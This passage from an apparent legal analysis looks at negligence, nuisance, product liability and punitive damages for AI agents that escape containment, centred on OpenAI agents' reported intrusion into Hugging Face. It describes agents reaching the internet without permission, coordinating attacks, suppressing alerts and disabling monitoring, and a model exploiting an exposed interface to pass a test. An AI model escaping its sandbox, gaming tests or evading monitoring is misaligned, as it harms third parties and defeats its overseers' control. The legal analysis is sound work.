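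A developer might cite this ruling to argue that only its programmers' expectations matter, and that they didn't expect an attack. But B2C2's program was deterministic (it always produced the same output from the same input) and its programmer had written every rule it followed, whereas nobody wrote a rule that sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. *Quoine* was also about what a party actually knew when making a contract, while negligence also covers what it should have known. The period the majority chose may be more useful to claimants, because if a company's knowledge counts until its software acts, so does everything OpenAI's staff learned in May and June.

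Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a character on the Character.AI app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company argued that it owed him no duty of care. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, disagreed at an early stage of the case, reasoning that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm that they were in a position to control.

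In Florida, a claimant only has to show that the defendant's conduct created a general zone of risk to establish a duty, but she has to show that the particular injury was foreseeable to establish causation. The harm can therefore be described broadly at the start of a case and more narrowly later. Garcia's case settled in January 2026, before it reached the later stage.

Conway also considered what Google had known, since Garcia claimed that Google's technology was behind the app. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports Garcia's allegations that Google had identified defects in an earlier model in internal reports and that its employees had studied the dangers to users. Conway thought these allegations went beyond ignoring red flags and could support a finding that Google actually knew the product was defective. Lawyers suing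 a developer over an escaped agent will want its internal safety research for the same reason.

Unlike *Quoine* and *Garcia*, *Benavides v. Tesla* involved a jury. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

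Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator and Tesla had warned drivers to pay attention. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) refused to end the case on that ground, because an accident can have several proximate causes and the victims had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Years earlier, federal safety investigators had recommended that Tesla restrict where drivers could use Autopilot and get better at detecting when they weren't watching the road. The court also recognised that a manufacturer is not automatically liable for every foreseeable accident.

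Autopilot shut itself off when a driver ignored its alerts. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this had happened to McGee 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on the day of the crash. He could turn the system back on by parking for a moment, and one of the victims' experts thought a longer wait would have prevented the accident.

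In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing partly that jurors had heard about earlier accidents that were not similar enough to this one. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026).

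Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages, which the court could reduce without changing the jury's finding on causation.

*Benavides* was a product liability case about a car that Tesla had sold to the man who misused it, whereas an escape from an internal test involves no careless customer to share the blame. The 23 shut-offs are still a good comparison for OpenAI's alerts in May and June, because in both cases the company's own system repeatedly recorded the dangerous behaviour and the company let that behaviour resume after a short interruption.

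More rulings may come from the lawsuits over ChatGPT in California. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve of them, including several over suicides, and paused OpenAI's attempts to have them dismissed. The claimants' lawyers had asked for this partly because of the "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbots. No ruling on foreseeability in those cases had become public by early December.

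### When a criminal misuses a released model

Imagine a company sells a coding model. A criminal tells the model he works for a security firm and gets it to write a program that locks other people's files. He uses the program on a dental clinic and demands $50,000. The clinic can't find him, so it sues the company.

The company will argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. Courts used to accept this argument readily, because people are generally entitled to assume that others will obey the law. It still works if the crime was unforeseeable or had little to do with the defendant's negligence. But it fails if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. If a hotel leaves its master keys on the front desk, it can't escape a guest's claim by pointing out that a thief used them. In the Crumbley case, Michigan judges refused to treat a son's deliberate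 shooting as a complete answer to the charges against his parents.

Companies that lose customers' data to hackers have made the same argument. In 2017 hackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau, through a flaw the government had publicly warned about months earlier. Equifax argued that the hackers' crime had broken the chain of causation. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia allowed the victims' negligence claims to continue because the company should have expected hacking.

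The clinic's case is harder, because Equifax was looking after the stolen data, while the model's developer had no connection with the clinic. The clinic also has to show that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. If the criminal could have got the same program from a free model or written it himself in a weekend, the developer may not have caused the damage.

Much would therefore depend on what the developer knew about this customer. Every developer of a coding model can foresee that some criminals will misuse it, especially now that a criminal has used Claude Code to run an extortion campaign. That general knowledge is a reason to screen requests, but it doesn't make the developer responsible for every theft. The clinic would have a much better case if the developer's filters had flagged the account three times in a week and nobody had closed it.

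OpenAI is making an argument of this kind in the lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim by one victim's family, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court's decision may become the first important ruling on whether a user's violent crime breaks the chain of causation between an AI developer's conduct and the victim's harm.

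OpenAI could not use this defence for the attack on Hugging Face, because there was no criminal. It also could not treat the agents' own decisions as the intervening act, at least in California, where the legislature has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

### Whether OpenAI could be surprised

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and has described its models' behaviour as unexpected. The California Attorney General's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

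Harm can be foreseeable even when it is unprecedented. OpenAI has a point about the scale, since hundreds of agents worked together for days against another company, and Hugging Face had never dealt with anything like it. But as Klonick acknowledges, safety researchers had warned for years that an agent might break out and attack a third party, although enthusiasts often dismissed the idea as speculation.

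OpenAI itself had also published a smaller example, in its September 2024 safety report on a model called o1. When the target program in a hacking exercise failed to start, the model scanned the test network, found a management interface left exposed by mistake, and used it to start its own copy of the target and read the flag. The model stayed inside the test environment, and OpenAI did not consider the episode dangerous. But it was a clear sign that a model that couldn't pass a test in the intended way might attack the equipment around it.

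The California Attorney General also relies on OpenAI's reassurances. He alleges that the company told the public its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage. If it did, OpenAI can hardly claim that it never considered a break-out. It could only argue that it thought the sandboxes would hold, which bears on how careful it was rather than on what it could foresee.

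Some of the other warnings are too general to be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A decade of speeches about cyberattacks is weaker evidence than a single alert from June. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees as seeing a "meaningful risk" that AI progress will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. That warning is about the future of humanity, and an engineer could not have learned from it that a package server needed attention.

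The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports OpenAI's remark that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. The remark supports California's claim only if the laboratories identified the problem before July. If they learned of it from the summer's intrusions, the remark is not evidence that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable.

The Attorney General is right that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but his word "entirely" goes too far, since nobody could have predicted the flaw or the way the agents organised themselves. By 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents had reached the internet without permission and had taken over a server to do it. From there, it was a short step to breaking into somebody's systems for agents that had spent weeks practising break-ins. A claimant would find it much harder to prove foreseeability for an intrusion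 in early May, before any of this had happened.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that never tested o1 on hacking exercises would have had no report that could be used against it. Courts can reduce this problem by expecting developers to know what a reasonable company would have found out, so that a company gains nothing by refusing to investigate. But that works only if somebody else has published enough for a court to determine what could have been discovered.

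### Earlier incidents and later defendants

In 1947 two men went into hospital in Chesterfield, England, for minor operations, and spinal anaesthetics left them paralysed. The hospital had kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had probably seeped in through invisible cracks. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that nobody had been negligent, because doctors did not learn of this danger until 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that did the same thing in 1954 would be negligent.

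The same pattern is likely with escaped agents. A developer can be honestly surprised by the first incident of a particular type, but once somebody has published it, the next developer is expected to know about it, even if it has never had an escape itself. A reasonable company running such tests would read about what went wrong at its competitors. UK Human Rights Blog likewise suggests that the publicity may have made later escapes foreseeable, even if the first was not.

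| Public since | What became known | What a later developer can hardly call a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 used an exposed management interface to pass a hacking exercise | A model may attack the equipment around its test |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 ExploitGym flags through weaknesses it was not supposed to use | A model may ignore the target it was given |
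| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face | An escaped agent may attack strangers |
| 26 August 2026 | Agents had worked together on a message board and found more than one unknown flaw in the same server | Closing one hole may not be enough |
| October 2026 | Agents that OpenAI used internally could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off | Monitoring may fail if agents can reach it |

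The misconfigured test environments at Anthropic and Meta also make similar failures foreseeable. A developer that runs hacking agents in 2027 without checking whether its sandbox is connected to the internet will not be able to plausibly claim that the resulting harm was a surprise.

But an incident puts developers on notice only of the risks it revealed. Suppose that in 2027 an agent escapes by emailing a maintenance contractor, posing as his manager and persuading him to plug in a network cable. The developer could fairly say that earlier agents had attacked software, not people. Under *Hughes*, though, that argument might not help much if the agent then broke into another company, as the earlier ones had.

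What is foreseeable to a developer may also not be foreseeable to its customer. A laboratory should know the details of OpenAI's technical report, but a court would not expect the same of a bakery that uses a coding agent to update its website. If the agent breaks into a supplier's database, the bakery may reasonably argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, but the developer that sold the agent cannot.

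### How hindsight can mislead a jury

Jurors deciding whether an accident was foreseeable already know that it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much this knowledge affects people's judgment. They asked some people whether a city should pay for an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter in case of a flood, and 24 per cent thought it should. They told others that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of that group thought the city had been negligent. Everyone had the same evidence about the risk. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference, so a judge can't rely on a jury instruction to correct the bias.

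Lawyers suing OpenAI will probably present the notes on the server, the May internet access and the June alert together. OpenAI's staff came across them over several weeks, in different teams, among a great many alerts that led to nothing. Seeing them together will make the attack look more predictable than it was. OpenAI is partly making this point when it concedes that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

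The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence of what people thought at the time. The June responders worked out what the agents were doing with the server before anyone had heard of an attack on Hugging Face, so that knowledge can fairly be held against OpenAI. The faulty training rewards deserve much less weight because OpenAI found them only afterwards.

Judges can also keep some evidence from the jury. In federal courts, a claimant can't use repairs that a company made after an accident to prove that it had been negligent, and California has a similar rule. The rule exists because companies might otherwise put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. OpenAI's decision to put more computing power into monitoring would therefore be poor evidence against it in a case about the July incident. The rule doesn't cover precautions that were already in use before an accident, so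 if another developer's agents escape, a claimant could cite everything OpenAI had changed by then as evidence against that developer.

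## Bringing a civil claim in negligence, nuisance or product liability

A company that sues in negligence over an escaped agent does not have to prove that anyone at the developer wanted the intrusion. The harm in an attack like the one on Hugging Face was probably foreseeable, so the parties would mostly argue about what the developer should have done and whether the victim's loss is recoverable. Nuisance and product liability avoid some of these difficulties, but neither fits a break-in that began in an internal test very well.

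### Proving that the developer was careless

Other developers' practices are evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they are not conclusive. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry takes too few precautions. However, a developer need not adopt research that is not yet established in practice.

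In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. So even if OpenAI proved that every major laboratory relied on a single barrier, a jury could still find that practice careless.

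Choi thinks a more lenient standard may suit AI better. Courts generally judge doctors by the customs of their profession, and accept a minority school of thought where doctors disagree. The same approach would give AI developers more freedom while their methods are still changing, but would still treat obviously unacceptable practices as negligent. Letting many hacking agents share one login to a server with internet access might be one such practice.

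A developer's own safety framework can be better evidence of what reasonable care requires than industry custom. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, including for catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the Act, but a negligence claimant may still be able to show the framework to a jury. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court accepted an employer's safety rules as evidence of the standard of care. Like industry custom, such rules are not conclusive, and companies would have a reason to promise less if they were.

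A broken rule is stronger evidence against a company when the rule is specific. Breaking a general promise to test responsibly proves little, but it would be very damaging if a company's rules required staff to stop a run after forbidden internet access and the company let the run continue.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

When neither custom nor a company's rules cover the precaution in dispute, judges may compare its burden with the harm it would have prevented, using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. Judge Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL.

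Suppose a laboratory can seal its test network by copying all the software its agents need into the sandbox and then cutting the last route to the internet. In this invented example, sealing the network costs $200,000 in staff time and delay and prevents nine out of ten escapes. An escape costs outsiders $10 million on average.

| | Before any escape | After a first escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an escape during the test if the network is not sealed | 1% | 20% |
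| Chance if it is sealed | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected loss that sealing prevents | $90,000 | $1.8 million |
| Cost of sealing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Is the precaution due? | No | Yes |

The first escape changed a reasonable company's estimate of the odds, while the cost of sealing stayed the same. With these figures, sealing is worthwhile if the chance of an escape exceeds about 2.2 per cent, so a claimant doesn't have to persuade the jury that the chance was exactly 20 per cent.

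The laboratory may have owed precautions even before the first escape. If the sealed network will serve twelve tests, each with a 1 per cent risk, sealing it prevents $1.08 million in expected losses. Even for a single test, the laboratory might have owed a cheaper precaution. Paying somebody $20,000 to watch the alerts would be worthwhile if it prevented $50,000 of loss, half the expected total. A sensible claimant therefore looks for the cheapest precaution the developer failed to take.

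The loss also has to include rare disasters. If one escape in 100 costs $1 billion and the others cost $10 million each, the average loss is almost $20 million, and sealing the network for the first test prevents an expected loss of about $179,000. But nobody knows how likely such a disaster is, and a small change in the guess can reverse the result. The formula is more useful for showing a jury how little a precaution cost than for calculating an answer. After its agents took over the package server in June, OpenAI's situation was much closer to the second column than the first.

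### Evidence inside the company

The developer holds most of the evidence a claimant needs, including alert logs, staff messages and earlier test results. A claimant can obtain some of it through a lawsuit by demanding documents and questioning employees under oath. If the company is reluctant, a judge can order it to comply while keeping its trade secrets confidential. Access to this evidence may be one of the main benefits of California's suit, since the state complains that its subpoenas produced little new information.

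A claimant can sometimes prove carelessness from the accident itself. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court let him sue them all and left them to explain what had happened. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court may likewise infer fault without examining the underlying data if a self-driving car runs a red light.

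That inference works only for accidents that don't normally happen unless somebody has been careless. An agent getting out through an internet connection left open by mistake, as Anthropic's did, is a good example. But an agent could exploit an unknown flaw even at a careful laboratory, so Hugging Face would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

### Losses of money alone

In October 2015, a well at the Aliso Canyon gas storage facility near Los Angeles began leaking, and the leak lasted almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the businesses could not recover their lost profits in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property. The gas company could foresee the losses, but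 that was not enough to make it liable. The court saw no sensible place to cut off liability, since a shop that loses customers also buys less from its suppliers, who then buy less from theirs.

Choi notes that courts often send such disputes to contract law, where the parties can agree in advance who bears the risk. This does not help a stranger who had no chance to negotiate. A minority of courts allow claims for purely economic loss if they can limit the claimants to an identifiable group, and Choi describes data breaches as a notable exception to the usual rule.

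Hugging Face could argue that its property was damaged, because the agents ran code on its machines and it had to rebuild them. OpenAI would reply that the machines still worked and that Hugging Face had only spent money. Hugging Face has the better argument, since an owner who cannot safely use a machine until she rebuilds it has lost the use of her property as well as any profit. But a California court could disagree, and the argument would not help a small company that lost sales while Hugging Face was cleaning up, which is in much the same position as the shops near Aliso Canyon.

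Other victims have little loss to claim. Axios mentions an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. That person missed an hour's exercise, which would not be worth suing over.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

A customer's contract with the supplier usually also limits what it can recover. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on claims including gross negligence and computer trespass.

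In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's claims of gross negligence and trespass proceed in *Delta v. CrowdStrike*. Choi defines gross negligence as failing to use even slight care. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had first tested the update on a single computer. On trespass, Delta alleged that it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike had put the code on its machines anyway. The judge decided only that these allegations, if true, could support the claims. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Delta would either lose or recover no more than a few million dollars.

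A business whose coding agent wipes its database could follow Delta's case, since proving gross negligence may get it past the contract's limits on liability. The missing precaution would also have been a very small burden, which favors a finding of negligence under the Hand formula. Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove gross negligence, because it had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its systems on any terms. Delta's trespass theory would not help Hugging Face much, because CrowdStrike meant to install the update, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant the agents to access Hugging Face's computers.

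### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face could also sue under section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's anti-hacking law. It allows the owner of a computer to claim compensation for damage or loss, including the cost of checking what an intruder changed. Suing under it would avoid the dispute about purely economic loss, but Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

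Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. But he said at the end of July that Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), attributes this to "structural reasons". Some possible reasons would not mean that Hugging Face's claim is weak. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer and helped with the investigation, and Hugging Face's business depends on the goodwill of AI developers. The costs that Hugging Face could prove may also be small compared with those of a long lawsuit.

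### LASST's suit against OpenAI

LASST instead sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Constantin reports that, according to CNBC, this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST is asking for an injunction (a court order prohibiting OpenAI from certain conduct), not damages.

LASST does not own any of the computers that the agents attacked, so it cannot sue under section 502 directly. Instead, it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and argues that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they breached section 502. A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff spent "dozens of hours"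 on the incident instead of other projects and gave three briefings about it.

That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue because its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. But time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count, and OpenAI will probably argue that a group whose purpose is to bring cases about dangerous technology was doing its normal work.

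LASST's larger difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. Section 502 applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it. Knowing access is easier to prove than the intentional access required by the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because LASST doesn't have to show that anybody at OpenAI wanted the agents inside Hugging Face. Under California's Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if they know the facts that make the act an offence, even if they don't know that it is illegal.

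LASST makes the argument in two ways (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first argument works only if a court attributes to OpenAI a state of mind that the law does not recognise in software. The second requires proof that an employee or officer knew about the access or chose not to find out. OpenAI says its first useful alert came after the attack had ended. Unless internal messages contradict this, LASST will struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the access while it was happening.

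Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, signed into law in 2025, doesn't solve this problem. LASST cites it to stop OpenAI from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but barring that defence doesn't remove a claimant's burden of proving knowledge. If a shopkeeper were accused of knowingly selling stolen bicycles, a law could forbid him to blame his automatic ordering system, but the claimant would still have to prove that he knew they were stolen.

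The section is more useful in a negligence case, where the claimant doesn't have to prove knowledge. A developer that failed to check its sandbox can't argue that the agent's own decisions, rather than the missing check, caused the damage, though it can still argue that a check wouldn't have prevented it.

LASST's second theory, which doesn't depend on knowledge, is that OpenAI's practices are unfair because the company makes risky decisions and leaves others to bear the consequences. Lotz reports that LASST points to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to prioritise cyber defence. This theory seems more promising than the one based on section 502, but California courts have never settled on one definition of an unfair practice, so the result is hard to predict.

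Even if LASST wins, part of the injunction might achieve little. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, but OpenAI could obey that order and still fail to notice another escape. An order to use a second barrier, or to stop every run after an unexplained alert, would do more to prevent escapes. Whitmer hopes that an injunction will push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

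OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court had not ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The Attorney General's position is stronger than LASST's because he does not have to show that his office lost money and he can ask for fines. His complaint of 16 November rests on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance.

As part of the unfair competition claim, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring them it tested its experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. Under this law, he doesn't need to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public. The claim covers what OpenAI said as well as what its agents did, so it avoids the question of who intended the intrusion.

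The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack counted as one, the maximum would be $1.75 million, a small sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counted as one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges can set lower fines, but the totals can still be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

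A public nuisance is something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual examples are a polluted river and a blocked road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that businesses and public bodies should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

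Bonta's best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face is over, whereas the lead paint was still on the walls and could be removed. Bonta answers that he is suing over a continuing practice, and he points to similar attacks discovered since July.

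The nuisance claim could also be too broad. Almost any company that sells insecure software puts many computers at risk, and judges may not want nuisance law to cover all of cybersecurity. The deception claim looks stronger, since a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff were seeing at the time.

OpenAI mainly objects that California has singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also told Boone that the company had created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, and that it had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated. The court had not ruled on either of his claims by early December.

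Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, takes the same legal route against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Whitmer is one of the lawyers. The complaint lists incidents including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Suing several companies avoids the objection that OpenAI is being singled out, but the claimants will have to connect each company's practices with a loss they themselves suffered.

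### Making careful developers pay

None of these negligence arguments lets a victim recover damages from a developer who took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if such care cannot eliminate the risk to strangers.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. A negligence claimant generally has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so in some cases there may be no such precaution. The mistake may have been to run the system at all, a decision that courts rarely examine in negligence cases. Under strict liability, a developer that expects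 to pay for the harm from every escape has a reason to run fewer agents, delay a test or fund the search for better methods.

Choi doubts that this incentive always works. Strict liability encourages companies to use what they know about reducing harm. But if AI developers don't know how to avoid harm at a reasonable cost, he argues, strict liability penalises them without producing safer methods. Weil could reply that the penalty still discourages companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity. Choi accepts that strict liability makes sense if one thinks AI is not ready for public release.

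Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence. His concern that liability will discourage developers from investigating risks doesn't clearly favour either negligence or strict liability. Under strict liability, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant of a risk, because it must pay for the harm anyway, but it has more reason to hide an incident that nobody has traced to it.

A better argument for negligence is that a court has to identify what the developer did wrong, and other developers can learn from the ruling. AI may also benefit people who never pay the developer, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may do less useful work than society wants. These are good reasons to be cautious about strict liability for ordinary software. They are less convincing when a company deliberately removes a hacking model's safeguards for a test, because the company can choose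 how many agents to run and the strangers at risk have no say.

Courts probably won't adopt Weil's rule by themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

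Legislatures have more freedom, and bills in New York (S8833) and Rhode Island (H8052) would move the law towards strict liability. A Rhode Island bill from 2025, S358, would have made developers pay injured strangers if a model did something that would be legally wrongful for a human, even if the developer had been careful. An advantage of that approach is that developers would not have to pay for everything their models do. For example, a company would have to compensate a rival whose files its agent stole, but not one that lost customers to a better product.

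### Defective products in America and Europe

American product liability already allows some claims without proof of negligence. In California, a manufacturer can be liable for selling a defective product, and injured bystanders as well as customers have been able to sue since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

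Choi points out that most product liability law now depends on what was reasonable, much as negligence does. He also notes that it is unclear whether AI is a product when a team keeps changing it behind the scenes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let product liability claims about the app's design proceed, which suggests some courts will accept such claims.

Product liability does not give Hugging Face an easy claim, because OpenAI had never put its research model on the market. It is more useful to someone harmed by a coding agent that a business has bought. Even then, the claimant usually has to show an injury or damage to property other than the product itself, so purely economic loss is again hard to recover.

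The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes some of the doubt by expressly treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

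Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their losses under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes. If a defect in a coding agent sold in 2027 made it wipe a student's laptop and a wedding photographer's archive, the student could claim for her family photographs, but the photographer could not claim for the pictures he sells. If the same agent broke into Hugging Face, the company could not claim under the directive at all.

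Internal tests are also mostly outside the directive, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service. A product can be put into service through its first commercial use in the EU, even if nobody has sold it yet. A claimant might therefore argue that the directive covers an unreleased agent that a laboratory was running in Paris, but the laboratory would reply that an agent still being tested has not yet been put into service.

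### Punitive damages and insurance

Ordinary damages compensate the victim, and intent makes little difference to the amount. Punitive damages are meant to punish, so the developer's state of mind matters more. To award them, section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a standard higher than the usual civil one but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Malice includes intent to injure someone and "despicable conduct" with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. A claimant therefore doesn't need to prove that a developer wanted an intrusion, but a careless mistake is not enough.

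The section also requires the claimant to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorised it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that managing agents are people with real authority over company policy, so OpenAI's on-call staff probably don't qualify. If OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board when they restarted the tests, Hugging Face would have a much better claim for its clean-up costs than for punitive damages.

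Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, even without malice, when an accident reveals a risk too large for any company to insure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escaped AI system causes $2 million in damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected cost of the larger disaster was $100 million, but if it had happened, the developer would have gone bankrupt and most victims would have received nothing. Charging the developer that $100 million after the smaller accident would give it a financial reason to guard against the larger risk.

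The logic is good, but current law is far from allowing such an award. Section 3294 would rule it out if the developer had only been careless. The award would also be 50 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more. A jury would also have to put a number on a catastrophe that has not happened.

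Proving intent rather than negligence can also make it harder for a claimant to collect damages. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code releases an insurer from paying for a loss caused by the insured's wilful act, but not for one caused by negligence alone. California also bars insurance from covering punitive damages. If a start-up's agent causes $20 million in damage and the company has only $1 million in the bank, its victims need the insurer to pay. Their lawyers may be better off proving that an engineer forgot to check a network setting than that the chief executive knew about the gap in containment and wanted the agent to use it.

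## Choosing whom to hold responsible, and the new offences proposed

Most victims would sue the company rather than one of its engineers, because the company has the money and the insurance. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work, so a civil claimant doesn't need to identify which employee was careless. Several companies may share liability, as Axios points out. One may have built the model, another may have run it, and a third may have supplied a faulty server. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warns businesses that their own AI agents may expose them to liability even when the agents are pursuing an objective that looks legitimate.

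A prosecutor usually has to be more specific about who was at fault, because a company acts through human beings and one of them must have had the guilty mind that the offence requires.

### How a company becomes guilty of a crime

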